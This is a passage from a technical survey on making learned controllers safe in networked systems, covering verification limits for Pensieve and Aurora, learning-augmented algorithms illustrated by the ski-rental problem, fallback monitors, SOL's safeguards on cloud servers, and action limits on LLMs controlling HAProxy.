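
diffRL's tests of Pensieve allow the bitrate to fall by two levels when throughput rises slightly, so a controller could drop from 4.3 to 1.85 megabits per second and still pass. Each test covers only a small rise in throughput. Two small rises in a row could each lower the bitrate by two levels, so the proof doesn't show that a much faster connection gets a higher bitrate.

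A proof may not apply to the network the operator runs. Aurora's original design uses a smooth activation function that many verifiers can't handle, so Zangooei and colleagues tested a version retrained with ReLU units. It performed comparably, but proofs about it don't carry over to the original.

### Can verifiers handle the closed loop?

Hè and colleagues built ReGuard partly because they consider formal verification impractical for controllers whose actions change their later inputs. Proving something about Sage's throughput, they argue, is "intractable in practice" because a verifier would have to model the neural network, the Linux kernel's timing, the queue and the changing link over hundreds of round trips. They also note that Canopy depends on congestion-control rules that don't carry over to other tasks.

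Zangooei and colleagues answer that their kind of property doesn't require such a model. A proof for every input in a range holds however the network reached that input. The verifier may consider input combinations that never occur in practice. These can make a property harder to prove, but they can't make a proof wrong. The verifier can also return irrelevant counterexamples, such as ones in which measured throughput rises while download times stay the same. An engineer has to rule out these cases and narrow the range.

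This answers the objection for rules about single decisions, and whiRL 2.0's proofs about Aurora extend the answer to some rules about long runs. But neither approach proves anything about performance. A controller that raised its rate by only 1% at each step would satisfy the rule that Aurora must eventually speed up in excellent conditions, yet it would need 70 steps to double its rate. Sage's slow recovery after a drop in bandwidth was a similar failure. Proving that a controller recovers quickly enough would require a model of the link. It would also have to cover hundreds of round trips, which seems far from feasible because whiRL 2.0 needed 4.5 hours for five steps of a much smaller network.

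A verifier might still help find such failures. Zangooei and colleagues note that their formula can compare two controllers on the same input, such as a learned one and a trusted rule-based one, to find situations in which they choose very different actions. They haven't tested this use, and an engineer would still need a simulator or a live trial to learn which controller chose better.

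## Fallbacks and limits on action: theory and tests

A verifier can prove that a controller follows a rule, but it cannot yet prove that the controller performs well on a changing network. The remaining approach is to limit the harm a learned model's mistakes can do. Theorists do this by proving a bound on the loss, and engineers by adding fallbacks and limiting the controller's actions.

### Consistency and robustness

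A learning-augmented algorithm uses a prediction without knowing how good it is. The usual measure of its performance is its cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) uses two versions of this ratio. Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is right, and robustness is the worst ratio across all predictions.

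Their main example is the rent-or-buy problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and doesn't know how many days the skiing will last. An autoscaler has the same problem when it decides whether to release an idle server. Keeping the server running costs a little every minute, like renting, while releasing it incurs a fixed cost to start another one later, like buying.

Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. In the worst case, this costs 19 when the best choice would have cost 10. With a prediction, the obvious rule is to buy at once if the forecast is 10 days or more and otherwise keep renting. This is ideal when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 5 days and the skiing lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 10, and the ratio grows with the length of the season.

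Kumar and colleagues add a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust. With a purchase price of b, the skier buys on day λb if the forecast is long (at least b days) and on day b/λ if it is short, rounding up. For a price of 10 and λ = 0.5, those are days 5 and 20:

| Forecast | Actual use | Cost of the rule | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, right | 10 days or more | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
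| Long, wrong | 5 days (the worst case) | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Short, right | Under 10 days | 1 per day | 1 per day | 1 |
| Short, wrong | 20 days or more | 19 + 10 = 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

The general bounds are 1 + λ when the forecast is right and 1 + 1/λ when it is wrong, or 1.5 and 3 here. The ratios in the table are slightly lower because the skier buys in the morning and doesn't pay rent that day.

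When the forecast is only slightly wrong, the rule overpays by less than in these worst cases. For example, if the forecast is 12 days and the skiing lasts 9, the rule pays 14 instead of 9, about 1.6 times as much.

Trusting the forecast more lowers the bound for a correct forecast but raises the worst-case bound. With λ = 0.2, the bounds are 1.2 and 6. With λ = 1, the rule ignores the forecast and both bounds are 2. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for large purchase prices no deterministic rule can improve one bound without worsening the other. The skier has to choose λ before learning whether the forecast is good.

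Following the forecast only some of the time doesn't bound the cost. Suppose the skier flips a coin at the start to choose between the obvious rule and the ten-day rule. If the forecast is short but the skier skis for 1,000 days, the average cost is (1,000 + 19) / 2, or about 510, which is 51 times the optimum.

These proofs cover one decision-maker with known prices. Zhao and colleagues point out that bounds for separate components don't simply combine, because the output of one component changes the problem the next one has to solve. If an autoscaler and a load balancer stay within 3 times and 2 times their own lowest costs, the two together may not stay within 6 times the lowest cost for the whole system.

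### Guarantees and safeguards

Zhao and colleagues separate formal guarantees of this kind from operational safeguards, such as fallbacks, circuit breakers and restricted sets of actions. A safeguard may work very well, but it has no worst-case bound unless someone proves one for that problem. Running a trusted controller alongside the learned one isn't enough to guarantee a bound, because by the time the system switches, it may have suffered losses that it can't recover. The survey's example of a safeguard is Autopilot, Google's system for setting jobs' resource limits. Autopilot makes gradual changes within fixed limits, and the evidence for it comes from production use, not a theorem.

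LRB, a learned policy that decides which object to discard when a cache is full, has no worst-case bound of its own. Later researchers added a protective rule called Guard and proved two results about the combination. It has the fewest possible misses when the predictions are perfect, and its expected number of misses is at most 2H + 2 times the minimum however wrong the predictions are. For a cache of k objects, H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1), so the bound for 100 objects is about 12 times the minimum. The proof depends on details of caching and leaves out the time spent computing predictions.

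ReForge's acceptance test and Meta's limit on how fast a service may shrink are safeguards in this sense. So are all the fallbacks and limits in the tests below, but the evidence for them covers only the conditions their developers tried.

### When to hand over to a fallback

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave Pensieve a fallback, buffer-based control, and compared three signals for switching to it:

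- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A simple model learns what download speeds looked like in training, using the average and spread of the last ten. If it classifies the recent speeds as unfamiliar three times in a row, buffer-based control takes over.
- **Disagreement among policies.** Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting points, each give their probabilities for the next bitrate. The system drops the two copies furthest from the average and measures how much the other three differ.
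- **Disagreement among forecasts of the score.** Five networks each predict the total future QoE of one Pensieve policy, and the system again measures the disagreement among the three closest to the average.

The tests used six sets of network speeds, two recorded in Norway and Belgium and four synthetic. Training Pensieve on each set and testing it on all six gave 6 pairs with the same training and test set and 30 with different ones. Pensieve beat buffer-based control on all 6 matched pairs and usually lost to it on the other 30.

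All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst scores on the mismatched pairs. The unfamiliar-input signal had the best average and the best worst case. Disagreement among score forecasts had the best single result, because it sometimes kept Pensieve running on unfamiliar networks that Pensieve could handle. With disagreement among policies, the average score was below that of picking bitrates at random. Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five copies may learn different but equally good policies, so they disagree even on familiar networks, and the threshold has to be so loose that the signal misses real problems.

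Switching too early loses some of the learned controller's advantage. On the matched pairs, the protected versions scored lower than plain Pensieve but higher than buffer-based control. Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that this loss was the same for all three signals, which makes the comparison on the mismatched pairs fair. Switching too late exposes the viewer to more of the learned controller's bad choices.

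The rule of three alarms in a row is a compromise between these two mistakes. The test video had 240 chunks. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a system that switched at the first alarm would almost certainly switch at some point in a session, even on a familiar network. Requiring three in a row would cut that chance to about 3% if the alarms were independent. The true figure would be higher because successive checks share most of their data. When the alarm is real, the rule delays the switch by two more chunks.

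The fallback must also perform well on the networks where it takes over. FDASH was the best controller on 5G in He and Liu's tests, but it would have been a very poor fallback on Wi-Fi.

### Safeguards for learning on cloud servers

Cloud servers run small management programs, called agents, next to customers' virtual machines. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) counted 77 kinds of agent on Microsoft's Azure servers and judged that 35% could benefit from learning on the server. A model that learns on the server can't be tested in advance because nobody knows what the customer will run.

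SOL is a framework for building such agents. It runs the model and the part that takes action in separate loops, so the agent can still act when the model is slow or stuck. Developers have to supply four safeguards:

1. The agent discards impossible readings before the model learns from them.
2. It regularly checks the model's accuracy. While the model fails the check, SOL replaces its predictions with cautious defaults but lets it keep learning, so it can recover.
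3. Every prediction has an expiry time. If no valid prediction arrives in time, the agent takes a safe action.
4. A separate check measures the effect on customers directly. If the harm passes a limit, the agent undoes its changes.

Each agent also has a clean-up function that engineers can run at any time without knowing how the agent works.

Wang, Berger and colleagues tested the safeguards by causing faults in two agents, one that raises processor speed when a workload would benefit and one that lends out a customer's idle cores:

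| Agent | Fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | 5% of readings are invalid | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Processor speed | Model always picks the top speed, on a workload limited by its disk | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Processor speed | Model stalls for 30 seconds just as the work ends | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| Idle cores | Model learns from periods when the customer was using every core | Slowest requests up to 40% slower | Well under 10% slower |

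A third agent moves rarely used data to slower memory while trying to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. On a workload designed to confuse it, the agent met this target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. With only the fourth safeguard, it once took several minutes to recover from a series of bad predictions. Adding the accuracy check prevented this problem. Wang, Berger and colleagues call the fourth safeguard a "lagging indicator" because it reacts only after customers are affected.

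These results come from one server and from faults that the safeguards were built to catch. A model that is only slightly wrong would be harder to detect. Even the broken model did well on a workload that always benefits from the top speed, and would have wasted power only once the workload changed. The agents can also fall back easily, because returning to normal speed or giving back the cores takes effect almost at once and loses only some efficiency.

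Researchers have begun to propose similar protection for the kernel, the core of an operating system. According to SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an article on a project to replace kernel policies with learned ones, today's policies rest on assumptions about workloads and hardware that no longer hold. In slides for a 2025 talk, Saxena, Chen and colleagues list the usual objections to learned policies: unsafe decisions on unfamiliar inputs, the computing time that models need, and decisions that nobody can explain. The paper behind the talk, *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (2025), proposes a framework that compiles guardrails into monitors running inside the kernel. Many kernel decisions take microseconds, so a separate program would often check them too late. The paper describes the design and its open problems but does not yet provide evidence that such guardrails work.

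### Hard limits on each action

A limit on actions blocks or reduces any action that is too large, without needing to detect that the model is wrong. For example, the rules that Hè and colleagues learned for Pensieve keep its bitrate within a range that depends on current conditions.

*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) tested fixed limits on large language models that control HAProxy, a widely used load balancer. At each 10-second step, the model reads each server's error rate, load and weight (its share of traffic), and can then change weights, drain a server (stop sending it new requests) or put a drained server back. Between two and three servers in every seven returned errors on 5% of requests throughout each run, and the model had to find and isolate them. Whatever the model proposed, the system allowed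 at most three actions and one drain per step, and no weight could change by more than 50 points on a scale of 1 to 100.

Across 224 runs, the 15 models hit these limits on 194 of about 11,900 steps (1.63%). The rate rose from 0.56% with three servers to 2.38% with nine, mostly because models tried to drain several servers at once. Small models caused many of the violations, and two of the best models never hit a limit. The limits probably didn't slow the models much. With nine servers, three of them faulty, the one-drain limit adds only 20 seconds between the first and third drains, while the models typically took more than two minutes.

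The larger models cut the errors that clients saw by about 88%, but draining servers concentrated the load on the remaining servers. The latency of the slowest 5% of requests rose from 15.6 to 40.4 milliseconds.

Chauhan and Pendyala conclude that the limits make otherwise unstable models safe to deploy and prevent the overreactions behind the worst results. The evidence doesn't support this, because every run had the limits switched on. Even with them on, one small model controlling three servers produced nearly eight times as many errors as doing nothing. The one-drain limit never triggered in the three-server runs.

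Doing nothing gave an error rate of about 1.7%, so the model's rate in that failure was about 13%. Sending all traffic to the faulty server would have produced only 5%, so the remaining errors probably came from periods when the model had drained every server. One drain every 10 seconds is enough to empty a group of three in 20 seconds, and none of the limits required a minimum number of servers to stay in use.

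The limits also didn't stop models from undoing correct decisions. In 149 runs, a model drained exactly the faulty servers at some point, but in 83 of them it had undone that decision by the end. The instructions may have contributed, since they said to restore a server gradually once its errors had stopped. A drained server gets no new requests, so it shows no errors whether or not it still has a fault.

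All the runs used the same kind of fault and the same random seed, and none had more than nine servers. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting how often a safeguard intervenes together with performance and the number of violations that still occur. An intervention rate of 1.63% on its own could mean either that the model rarely proposed dangerous actions or that the limits missed most of them.

### Acting while recovery is still possible

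A monitor can help only while its signal is available and the damage is still avoidable. Take a video player with 12 seconds in its buffer and a learned controller that keeps requesting 4-second chunks at 2.85 megabits per second. The connection drops to 1.5 megabits per second, so each chunk now takes 7.6 seconds to download:

| Chunk | Buffer at the request | Stall | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
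| 1 | 12.0 s | 0 s | 8.4 s |
| 2 | 8.4 s | 0 s | 4.8 s |
| 3 | 4.8 s | 2.8 s | 4.0 s |

If a fallback takes over before the third request, it can choose the lowest quality, 0.3 megabits per second. That chunk arrives in 0.8 seconds, and the buffer rises to 8 seconds without a stall. A monitor that raises an alarm after each slow download and hands over after three alarms in a row would do so only after the third chunk, when the picture has already frozen. A monitor that counts stalls would be just as late. In Agarwal and colleagues' video-call tests, the fallback also took over too late, once the call was already overloading the network.

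Checking the action instead of its result would avoid the delay. Before the third request, the player can calculate that the chunk will take 7.6 seconds to download at the current speed, with only 4.8 seconds of video remaining. It can then refuse the request without deciding whether the network is unfamiliar. This check works only if the speed estimate is current. If the connection drops just after a request, the player has to wait or abandon the download and lose the part already received.

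A larger buffer gives a monitor more time to react. With 60 seconds of video buffered at the start, the same controller would not cause a stall until the sixteenth chunk, nearly two minutes after the drop, and a rule of three alarms would be safe.

For an autoscaler, spare capacity serves the same purpose as the buffer. Suppose a service has 20% of its capacity free, load is growing by 10% of capacity per minute, and new copies take 90 seconds to start. The service will be full in two minutes, so a monitor must request more copies within 30 seconds. If it acts only when latency rises, the service will already be full, and users will face at least 90 seconds of overload.
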